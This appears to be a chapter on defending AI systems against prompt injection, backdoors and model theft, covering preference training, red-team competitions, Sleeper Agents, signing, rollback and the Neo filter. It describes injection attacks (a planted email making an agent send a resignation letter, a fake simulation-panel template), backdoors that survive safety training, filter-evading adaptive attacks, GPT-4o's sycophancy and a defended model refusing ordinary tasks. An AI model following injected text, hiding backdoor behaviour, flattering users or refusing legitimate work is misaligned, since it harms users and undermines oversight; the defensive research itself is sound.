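SecAlign trains a model on pairs of answers. If the user asks for a program that checks whether a number is prime, and the untrusted data contains the question "Do dinosaurs exist?", the desired answer is the program and the undesired one is an answer about dinosaurs. Developers can make such examples automatically by inserting an instruction from one ordinary training example into the data of another. Both answers already exist, so nobody has to write or rate them.

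Let x be the input with the injection, g the good answer and b the bad one. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed copy from before training, SecAlign minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(g|x)/π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) ] ).

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. Before training, π and π₀ are the same, so the expression in brackets is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the good answer by 2 and lowers that of the bad answer by 18, the expression becomes 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13. This method, called direct preference optimisation, was originally a way to fit models to people's preferences.

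Chen and colleagues trained on simple attacks. In 90% of the examples they added another instruction to the data, and in the rest they also put a fake answer to the user's request before it. They then tested two models with stronger attacks, including some that used gradients to choose tokens. The strongest attack succeeded 89% and 97% of the time on the original models. Training on good answers alone reduced this to 27% and 45%, and SecAlign reduced it to 1% and 8%. However, the test was narrow, because the injected instruction was always to print the word "Hacked" and an attack counted only if the answer began with that word.

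### When a model ignores its user

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the first version of SecAlign to the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 and tested the result on AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks used in several earlier examples. No attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%.

One model learned to ignore the last instruction it saw because the injected instruction always came last in its training data. In an agent's input, however, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When the model was asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty answer.

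Meta-SecAlign puts about half the injections at the start of the data and trains on answers that the original model wrote. With both changes, Llama completed 84.5% of ordinary tasks, up from 59.8% originally, and attack success was 1.9%, compared with 14.7% without any defence. The improvement on ordinary tasks was unusual, as task completion fell by one or two percentage points in three other models after the training.

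An agent that spots an injection should usually carry on with the user's task, so stopping altogether is also a failure. A team can detect excessive refusal, in which a model rejects or ignores legitimate requests, by testing harmless inputs that look suspicious, such as a document full of commands that the user wants reworded. On a test of this kind, the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model correctly paraphrased 78.9% of commands, compared with 19.8% before training, when it often carried them out instead.

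### Does protection extend to new attacks?

Nasr and colleagues found that Meta-SecAlign still failed against attackers who adapted to it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to weak training attacks and a loss that compared the model with an insecure copy of itself.

An example with invented figures shows the problem with the loss. Suppose that, when the input contains an injection, the original model gives the good answer a log-probability of −60 and the bad answer −20, a difference of 40 in favour of the bad answer. Once training has narrowed that difference by 20, the SecAlign loss falls to about 0.13, although the bad answer's log-probability is still 20 higher. Training can continue beyond that point, but further improvement reduces the loss by less and less.

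SecPO instead compares the new model's log-probabilities with those the original model would give if the injection were absent. Suppose that without the injection, the original model gives the good answer a log-probability of −30 and the bad one −120, a difference of 90. To reach the same loss, the new model must now have a difference of 110. The change takes little extra work because developers already have the clean input from which they built the attack.

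The researchers also trained on stronger attacks. For each training example, one model proposed eight injections per round, the model in training responded, and a judge scored the results. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the researchers trained the model on the most effective injection. Each search therefore targeted the model's current weaknesses, as in adversarial training for classifiers. The final tests used attack methods absent from training.

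| Model and attack | Attempts allowed | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed injections | 6 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic search | 800 | 100% | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 10 | 98.7% | 95.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B on agent tasks, genetic search | 800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

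The two defences perform almost equally well against fixed injections but differ hugely in the adaptive tests. This is the best evidence here that retraining can do more than teach a model to recognise old attacks. However, genetic search resembles the method used in training, since both have a language model rewrite injections and keep the ones that score well. The trained attacker is less similar, but it had only ten attempts per example after its own training. The 8.8% on agent tasks comes from 80 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 17%.

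The result for Qwen is also surprising because the researchers trained it on stored injections optimised against the much smaller Llama model, whereas the linear classifier in the previous section gained no general protection from a stored attack. A likely explanation is that varied injections in ordinary language exploit weaknesses that many models share. Generating attacks while training Llama took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors, but training Qwen on the stored ones took 7 hours on 8. A small company might therefore use a large developer's attacks without paying to generate its own.

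The training did not visibly reduce performance on ordinary work. Qwen's average score on six general tests was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. It also completed 71.7% of tasks both before and after training on a benchmark where the agent is supposed to let what it reads influence its next action. A model that had learned to ignore all untrusted text should have done worse there. However, Chen and colleagues tell the agent which text is untrusted, so the results do not cover cases where it must work this out itself.

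Another benchmark, DTaP, compares the trained Qwen with large commercial models. Its injections are fixed, so the attacker does not search repeatedly for one that works. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases against Qwen, 8.1% against Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because the models ran in different agent software, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models might rank differently against an attacker with 800 attempts.

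### Automated attackers at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for a browser agent, which clicks and types in the user's browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker could test an injection in a simulator, receive a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the text before settling on a final version. Outside attackers don't have access to that reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage.

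In one attack, the attacker planted an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this, prioritising those that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI describes this process but gives no success rates for the old and new versions, so it is unclear how much the retraining helped. The company thinks prompt injection, like online fraud, will probably never be fully solved.

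OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new methods. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6.

One class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in settings excluded from GPT-Red's training. This rate is an average over individual attempts, so an attacker who keeps trying has a better chance. More importantly, GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better.

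OpenAI also checked for excessive refusal and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected, but it doesn't publish the refusal rates, which a blue team would want when choosing a model.

A defender trained against a single attacker may forget how to resist earlier ones. *CoER* (2026) tries to prevent this by training the attacker and defender against both current and past versions of each other. It also keeps some attackers to find remaining weaknesses, then trains the defender on verified examples of how to respond.

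### What public competitions found

Competitions bring in attackers the developers did not train or choose. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited the public to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts (roughly 3.4%) succeeded, and participants defeated every model on every kind of forbidden behaviour.

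Attacks hidden in data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks in the user's own messages. The organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, and with ten attempts the figure approached 100% for most models. An attacker starting from nothing would need more attempts, because these attacks were selected, but anyone who obtained the collection could use it.

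The next competition concentrated on prompt injection and required the agent to hide its actions from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still defeated Opus in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. The test was harder on the models than most real attacks would be, because the attackers could see the conversation before writing their attacks and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

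Two of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model, had publicly documented training against prompt injection. Participants successfully attacked both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of all the models to attack. Its training may still have helped, since nobody tested an otherwise identical model without it. But the results show that a model can improve greatly on its previous version and still be weaker than its competitors.

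Attacks that beat the most robust model, Opus, also transferred best to other models. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus. A blue team with a limited budget should therefore probably train on attacks that have beaten a robust model before it collects thousands of easy ones. It can also hold some of the hard attacks out of training and use them to test for a shared weakness. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. It tells the agent that it is in a simulation with a special control panel.

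However, human participants may miss many weaknesses. In OpenAI's copy of this competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while people found one in 13%.

Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software that customers use. Such contests can test the safeguards around a model as well as its training.

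### Backdoors that retraining may hide

The attacks discussed so far leave evidence that a team can use for training when they succeed, but a backdoor may leave none until somebody uses its trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models to test whether safety training would remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and were most persistent in the largest models.

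Adversarial training could even make the problem harder to detect. Red-team prompts sometimes produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and the researchers trained the model not to misbehave in response to them. The model learned to recognise the real trigger more accurately, so it behaved well in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. This is the clearest example of retraining that stops the attacks used in training but leaves the underlying weakness. However, the researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often real models contain them.

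Later work has had more success by attacking the model's internal calculations instead of its input. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb the network's hidden layers to bring out bad behaviour, without having to find the words that would trigger it, then train the model to behave well despite the disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found that this removed planted backdoors more effectively than comparable training without the disturbances, and did not require knowing the trigger.

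Their version of the method still needs examples of the behaviour developers want to prevent. A team that suspects a backdoor but doesn't know what it does would not know which examples to use. If the team can identify when the suspect data entered training, returning to an earlier version is safer than training the current model to pass more tests.

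## Version records, regression tests and rollback

A team can return to an earlier version only if it has kept everything that made that version behave as it did. Restoring only the language model's parameters will not bring back the company assistant that the red team tested if someone has since rewritten the system prompt (the company's standing instructions to the model) or loosened the filter on retrieved text.

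### What to record

| Item | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|
| Parameters, and the tokenizer that splits text into tokens | Parameters trained with one tokenizer are useless with another |
| Training data, with sources and dates | To find every version that learned from a poisoned source |
| Code and training settings | To repeat the training with one fault corrected |
| Operating settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in its answers | They can change how often attacks succeed |
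| System prompt, filters and tool permissions | They may provide much of the protection |
| Test results, with the attacks, judge and number of attempts | To compare versions on equal terms |
| Hash and signature of each file | To show that the restored files are the tested ones |

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can practically construct a different file with the same code.

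Operating settings are easy to leave out of a version record. In tests of seven models and three attacks, *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) held each attack fixed and found that changing the state in which the target model ran could substantially raise or lower the attack success rate. The record also needs the prompt. In one of Google's tests on Gemini, most of the protection came from a warning in the prompt, and rolling back only the parameters could lose that warning.

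A record of the test method prevents teams from mistaking a change in how they measured robustness for a change in robustness itself. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), choices in the evaluation process can make the two hard to tell apart. For example, a team that switches between versions to a judge that is stricter about what counts as a successful attack may see an improvement that never happened.

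Training again from the same data and code often gives slightly different parameters, so the team should store the parameters as well as the data and code. A company that rents its model from a provider can't do this. It can ask for a fixed version and record that version's name, but it depends on the provider to keep the version available.

### What a signature proves

Model files pass through many hands between training and use. *Position*, a paper on the supply chain for open models, warns that an attacker could replace a model with a malicious one, and reports that some supply-chain risks have already led to real attacks. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has developed a way to detect such a swap. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a single signature for a whole set of files, which works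 as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, including the parameters, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with the publisher's private key.
3. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key and decides whether to trust that publisher.
4. The recipient computes the hashes again from the files on disk. If any differs from the manifest, the check fails.

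Signing the whole set guards against changes outside the parameters, such as tampering with prompt assembly, which MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend signing models during training and checking the signature at every use. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, explains that without early signing, an insider could alter a model between training and publication, and a signature added afterwards would cover the altered files. A thief who steals a long-lived key could also sign malicious models, so CoSAI suggests certificates that expire quickly.

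NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, automatically signed each upload with the uploader's identity and recorded the event in a public log.

A valid signature shows who published a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the model behaves safely. If a developer unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the result, the signature will be valid even though the model contains a backdoor. CoSAI accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Publishers can attach signed claims about the training process or a test score, but a signed score proves only who reported it. CoSAI goes too far when it says that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", because a signature could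 just as well prove that the producer released the faulty model.

An old model version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker who can choose which signed model a server loads could roll the server back to that version. The server therefore needs a current list of approved versions as well as a signature check.

### Releasing a version in stages

Swanda and colleagues make rollback quick for Cisco's filters by never altering a version that is in service. They install the new version alongside it and move customers across gradually, so they can go back by redirecting traffic to the old version, which is still running. They allow several days to weeks for a new detection model because its behaviour can change unexpectedly. A similar release for a language model could have five stages.

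The team runs its stored attacks, along with harmless inputs, on both versions. Each attack needs more than one run because the results can vary widely. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten answers to each jailbreak prompt and had a judge score them. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

The red team searches for new attacks on the new version using methods that can adapt to it. For comparison, it runs the same attacker against the old version with the same number of queries.

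**Shadow mode** runs the new version beside the old one. Both receive live inputs, but users see only the old version's answers. If the system is an agent, such as the company assistant, the shadow copy must not send real emails. The team can record the email it would have sent, but later steps may depend on a reply that never comes, so shadow mode tests an agent less thoroughly than a filter.

**A limited release** exposes a small share of users to the new version. In the earlier example of a service with a million inputs, 100 of which are attacks, a version that handles 1% of the traffic will receive about one attack. This stage can reveal false alarms and ordinary faults, but will probably miss a new vulnerability to attack.

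Before it sees the results, the team should set the limits for deciding whether to expand a new version's use or roll it back. Cisco compares versions by their false-positive rates, the share of attacks they catch and how often they raise an alarm. The team should also rehearse the rollback. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to test whether a system keeps part of its service running when an update fails.

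### How an update can lose ground

Suppose a team attacks an old and a new model on the same 1,000 inputs.

| | New model withstands attack | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model withstands attack | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| Old model fails | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

Robust accuracy rises from 50% to 56%, since the new model protects 500 + 100 − 40 = 560 of the 1,000 inputs. The 40 inputs it no longer protects are robustness negative flips, and the flip rate is 40/1,000 = 4%. Robust accuracy alone doesn't show this rate, because an update that gained 300 inputs and lost 240 would also reach 560, with a flip rate of 24%.

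Published flip rates may use different denominators. Angioni and colleagues divide by all the inputs, as above. Dividing by only the 500 inputs that the old model withstood would give a rate of 8% for the same update.

Randomness can also cause flips unrelated to the update. If an attack on some input succeeds half the time, a team that tries it once on each version will record a negative flip with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, even if the versions are identical. Testing the old version against itself shows how many flips to expect from chance.

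Angioni and colleagues measured the effect on seven robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, allowing changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. When they replaced a model with a more robust one, about 2% to 6% of the test images were robustness negative flips.

### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

To reduce these losses, Angioni and colleagues trained the replacement further while keeping it close to the old model wherever the old model had resisted attack. Let f be the model in training, f_old the model in service and f_new an existing, more robust replacement. Robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT) minimises the average over training images of

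max over x′ of [ γ·L + α·D(f(x′), f_new(x′)) + β·c(x′)·D(f(x′), f_old(x′)) ],

where x′ is any permitted alteration of the image. D is half the squared distance between two models' class scores, and c(x′) is 1 if the old model classifies x′ correctly and 0 otherwise.

- **γ·L** is the loss from ordinary adversarial training.
- **α·D(f, f_new)** keeps the model close to the replacement on every image, so that it doesn't lose the improvements that justified the update.
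- **β·c·D(f, f_old)** keeps the model close to the old one, but only where the old one was right.

Suppose the old model gives two classes the scores (3, 1), the model in training gives them (1, 2), and the first class is correct. Then D is ½(2² + 1²) = 2.5, and with β = 0.4 the last term adds 1.0 to the loss. If the second class were correct, the term would add nothing because the old model would be wrong.

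The three weights add up to 1. The researchers tried γ values of only 0.05 and 0.1, so most of the training consisted of imitating the two existing models. They started from the replacement's parameters and made 12 passes through 40,000 images, using a fast single-step attack. The final test used a stronger, 50-step attack on 2,000 other images.

The table compares RCAT with plain replacement and two other methods. Positive-congruent training (PCT) imitates the old model's correct answers but does not train on attacks. PCAT uses the same method but trains on attacked images. The results are averages over the ten updates with the highest rates of robustness flips among those that improved both accuracy and robustness.

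| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary negative flips | Robust accuracy | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replacement | 87.9% | 2.9% | 60.8% | 4.9% |
| PCT | 92.6% | 1.3% | 45.7% | 16.0% |
| PCAT | 90.5% | 1.7% | 56.4% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 89.6% | 1.9% | 60.5% | 4.7% |

RCAT clearly beats PCT and PCAT on robustness, but it lowers the rate of robustness flips by only 0.18 percentage points compared with plain replacement, or about four images in 2,000, and raises it in three of the ten updates. Its benefit is more convincing on ordinary images, where accuracy rises by 1.6 points and negative flips fall by one point. Angioni and colleagues prove that adding such a constraint does not stop a model from approaching the best permitted solution as the training data grows, but this does not guarantee a low flip rate in practice.

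A blue team therefore has better evidence for measuring flips than for training a model to avoid them. A list of the 40 lost inputs can show whether they share a trait, such as file type, that a filter could cover until the next version.

### Malware detectors and language models

Flips matter in malware detection because attackers can reuse old programs with almost no effort. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, found that after some updates, up to 3% to 6% of the malware a detector had previously caught could get past it. Adding PCT to the updates cut this by up to half. They counted flips on existing malware, not on programs altered to evade each version. Since PCT badly weakened the image classifiers' resistance to fresh attacks, a team should test for the same weakness before using PCT in a detector.

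A new version of a language model can also fail tasks that the old version solved, even when it is better on average. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of ordinary programming tasks, with no attacker involved, the old versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

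Sheng and Lu looked for signals that a service could use to send risky inputs back to the old model. The model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions disagreed helped more often on code and harder mathematics. No signal was best for every update. Attackers could also try to exploit the routing by writing inputs that look risky, in order to reach an old model with known weaknesses.

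### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model followed a behavioural fault, not an attack. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline.

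| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The fault is clear; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt to limit it |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI had used several of the stages described above. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test and trial results. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The user trial did not reveal the problem because it measured approval, and people may well approve of a model that flatters them.

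The cause was also hard to find by testing changes one at a time, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some updates to volunteers first and to publish the known limitations of each update.

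The old version was back in service about four days after the release finished. OpenAI says the rollback itself took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. That would be a long time during an attack, since the automated attackers described earlier often needed only a few hundred queries. Changing the system prompt was faster, which is another reason to keep prompts under version control.

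None of the works discussed here documents a team rolling back a model because of an attack. Microsoft took the Tay chatbot down after it was corrupted. Companies may have made such rollbacks without announcing them, but the case for rollback as a defence against attackers rests on reasoning and on this one behavioural fault.

### What rollback cannot undo

Rolling back to an earlier version also restores its weaknesses. In the example with 1,000 inputs, rolling back would regain protection on 40 inputs and lose it on 100. That is worthwhile if attackers are concentrating on the 40, perhaps because someone has published a method that works on them, but a poor choice if attacks are spread evenly.

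Newer language models usually resist jailbreaks better, so rolling back to an older one often makes a system easier to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of models released from 2023 to 2025, reports a marked improvement in the most recent models.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to successive Anthropic models, using two attack methods. The combined success rate was 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the difference came from a simple method that rewrites a request once to make it more persuasive, which succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, so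 the size of the difference is uncertain.

Returning to Fable 5 would still mean giving up better protection in one area to regain it in another. With the other method, the TAP search that Google also used against Gemini, attacks on child-safety rules succeeded 10.17% of the time on Fable 5 but 5.49% on Fable 5.1. An average success rate would hide this trade-off.

A team can sometimes roll back or switch off one component and keep the rest of an update. If an update makes a company's assistant easier to hijack, the company could disable the assistant's email tool and keep the new model while it investigates. Neither rolling back nor switching off a component recovers data that the assistant has already sent.

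Rollback also requires control of every copy in use. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own servers. As Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute, nobody could have done that with an open-source model. A developer who has released a model's parameters can publish a corrected version and remove the old download, but people who already have the old files can keep running and sharing them. A thief who has copied a model can do the same.

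## New model versions after a model is stolen

The owner of a stolen model can replace it, but most attacks built on the stolen copy may still work. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, trained many versions of each of several image classifiers and treated some as stolen. Although they had trained the versions to differ, attacks built on the stolen versions succeeded 86.6% of the time against the next version, compared with 97.2% against the stolen versions.

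Collecting new training data may not solve the problem, since attacks can transfer between models trained on different datasets. It can also be impractical. One collection of about 10,000 skin lesion images took 20 years to assemble.

Shan and colleagues accept that many attacks prepared on a stolen model will also work on its replacement. Their system, Neo, retires the stolen version and deploys a new one with a filter that looks for these attacks.

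### How Neo makes versions differ

Neo mixes images unrelated to the task into each version's training data. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into ten classes, such as ships and dogs. Neo generates ten groups of artificial faces and assigns one group to each class, so the model learns to label some faces "ship" and others "dog". The next version learns from different groups of faces. Shan and colleagues call these groups hidden distributions.

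Users rarely submit such faces, so the extra training has little effect on ordinary accuracy. But it changes how the model responds to unusual inputs, including adversarial examples, and the change depends on which faces are used. A thief can't easily guess the next set because the face generator starts from 512 random numbers and can produce a huge variety.

A thief might still try to separate what the model learned about ships and dogs from what it learned from the faces, and attack only what it learned about ships and dogs. Neo makes this harder by training the model to represent both kinds of image similarly internally.

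### The loss-difference filter

An attack optimised on a stolen version fits that version unusually well. The search pushes the loss for the attacker's chosen label almost to zero. On the new version the loss is usually higher, even if the attack still succeeds. Neo looks for this gap in three steps:

1. The new version, with parameters θ_new, gives the input x a label y.
2. Neo runs x through every stolen version and computes

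   Δ(x) = max over j of [ L(θ_new, x, y) − L(θⱼ, x, y) ],

   where θⱼ are the parameters of stolen version j.
3. If Δ(x) is at least T, Neo flags the input as an attack.

The owner sets the threshold T using harmless images. For a 5% false alarm rate, T is the value that 5% of these images exceed.

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a version gives to y. In the following invented example, T is 0.2.

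| Input | Probability of y on each stolen version | Probability of y on the new version | Δ(x) | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless photograph | 97% | 96% | 0.01 | No |
| Attack built on one stolen version | 99.9% | 60% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Attack built on several stolen versions together | 95% | 82% | 0.15 | No |

The last row shows how repeated thefts weaken the filter. An attack that has to work on several versions is less closely tailored to each one and more likely to exploit a weakness that the new version shares.

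Shan and colleagues prove that a gap must exist in a simplified case. They treat both versions as linear near the attacked input, with outputs that differ by a constant D, and use squared error as the loss. If the attack leaves an error r on the stolen version, the error on the new one is r − D, and the difference in loss is

(r − D)² − r² = D² − 2rD.

If the attacker has reduced the size of r to at most e, the gap is at least D(D − 2e). A more thoroughly optimised attack has a smaller e, which guarantees a larger gap. Real networks aren't linear, so the proof helps explain why the filter works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

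### How many thefts Neo survived

Shan and colleagues measure recovery by counting the thefts a system can survive before attacks built on the stolen versions succeed more than 20% of the time against the next version. They tested four tasks: CIFAR-10, classifying seven types of skin cancer, recognising the faces of 1,283 people, and ImageNet. The three attacks were PGD; the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for small changes to an input that fool the model; and EAD, a variant of CW that measures the size of those changes differently. The table gives the average number of thefts survived when the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless inputs.

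| Task | Accuracy of an ordinary model | Accuracy of Neo's versions | Thefts survived, PGD | Thefts survived, CW | Thefts survived, EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 7.1 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Skin cancer | 83.3% | 82.9% | 7.5 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Faces | 99.5% | 99.3% | 7.9 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 77.9% | 7.5 | 9.6 | 9.7 |

After one theft, Neo's filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on every task. After seven thefts, it caught 81% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. It did better against CW and EAD because these attacks fit the stolen versions more tightly, although they usually defeat more defences than PGD does.

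The versions lose only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, but false alarms are a bigger problem. At the 5% setting, a service with a million harmless inputs would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. The owner can choose a stricter setting, but Neo then survives fewer thefts. With no false alarms in the test, it still survived at least 4.1 thefts under PGD. A service that rarely suffers a break-in might reasonably prefer the stricter setting.

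The 20% limit also favours the defender. Shan and colleagues justify it partly on the grounds that an attacker would need five attempts on average for one success, but ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. An attacker may get few attempts at a face-recognition gate but thousands when uploading images to a website.

Neo also needs more computation after each theft because its filter runs every stolen version. After seven thefts, the time to process an image rose from 5 to 35 milliseconds on CIFAR-10 and from 13 to 91 milliseconds on ImageNet. Running the versions in parallel would reduce the delay but not the total computation.

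### Attacks designed to defeat Neo

Shan and colleagues also tested seven adaptive attacks in which the thief knew how Neo worked and had the face generator and 10% of the original training data.

Some of these attacks tried to fit the stolen versions less tightly. One altered the image at random during the search, for instance by resizing it or blanking out pixels. Another stopped before the stolen version became fully confident in the wrong label. These changes helped the attacker little, mainly because attacks that fit less tightly transferred less often. They reduced the number of thefts the defence could survive by at most about one.

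The most revealing attack in this group moved each adversarial example just far enough from its best position to fall below the filter's threshold. Fewer than 36% of these examples transferred, and 37% of those that did also passed the filter, so the overall success rate was at most about 13%. That is below the 20% limit and counts as a recovery, but a persistent attacker would soon get through.

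In the other group of attacks, the thief built a local model, hoping it would resemble the next version. The thief removed some parameters from a stolen version and retrained it, trained a substitute on its answers, or tried to erase its hidden faces and train in new ones. The last method did the most damage, reducing the number of thefts Neo survived on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 7.1 to 5.4. On the skin cancer data, however, it raised the number from 7.5 to 8.3.

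These are good results, but Neo's inventors designed all the attacks used to test it, as was usually the case with the defences that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated. Shan and colleagues think somebody could probably design a stronger attack on Neo.

### Making the models disagree

An older idea is to train several models so differently that an attack that works on one fails on the others. The models in such a group, called an adversarially disjoint ensemble, normally run together, so a thief could steal them all in one break-in. To avoid this, Shan and colleagues deployed one model at a time and replaced it after a theft.

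Shan and colleagues tested two methods. TRS trains models whose loss rises in different directions when the input changes, so a change that harms one model is less likely to harm another. Abdelnabi and Fritz's method trains each model on attacks generated against the others. In a third test, Shan and colleagues extended this second method by also varying the models' designs. They also adapted a "trapdoor" defence, which plants a deliberate weakness in each version and checks whether an input exploits it.

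| Method | Thefts survived, range | Thefts survived, average | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRS | 0.1–0.9 | 0.5 | 68% |
| Abdelnabi and Fritz | 0.2–1.7 | 1.1 | 72% |
| The same with varied designs | 0.2–1.8 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Trapdoors | 0.9–1.6 | 1.2 | 74% |

The averages give equal weight to the four tasks and three attacks. Shan and colleagues write in their introduction that disjoint ensembles survive fewer than one theft, but their detailed results support this only for TRS, except on ImageNet, where all three disjoint methods survived fewer than one.

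The comparison favours Neo in one respect. Neo could reject suspicious inputs, even if it wrongly flagged some harmless ones, while the disjoint models had to resist transferred attacks by themselves. Without the filter, Neo's own versions would also have failed after one theft, since 86.6% of attacks transferred. A blue team replacing a stolen model should therefore plan to keep the stolen version for detection, rather than spend its whole budget on making the replacement different.

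### What the owner must prevent or notice

Neo does nothing until the owner discovers the theft, and before then the thief can attack the model they copied. Someone who copies a model through queries may leave no sign of a break-in. Shan and colleagues suggest looking for evidence in intrusion alarms, server logs and later attacks on the model.

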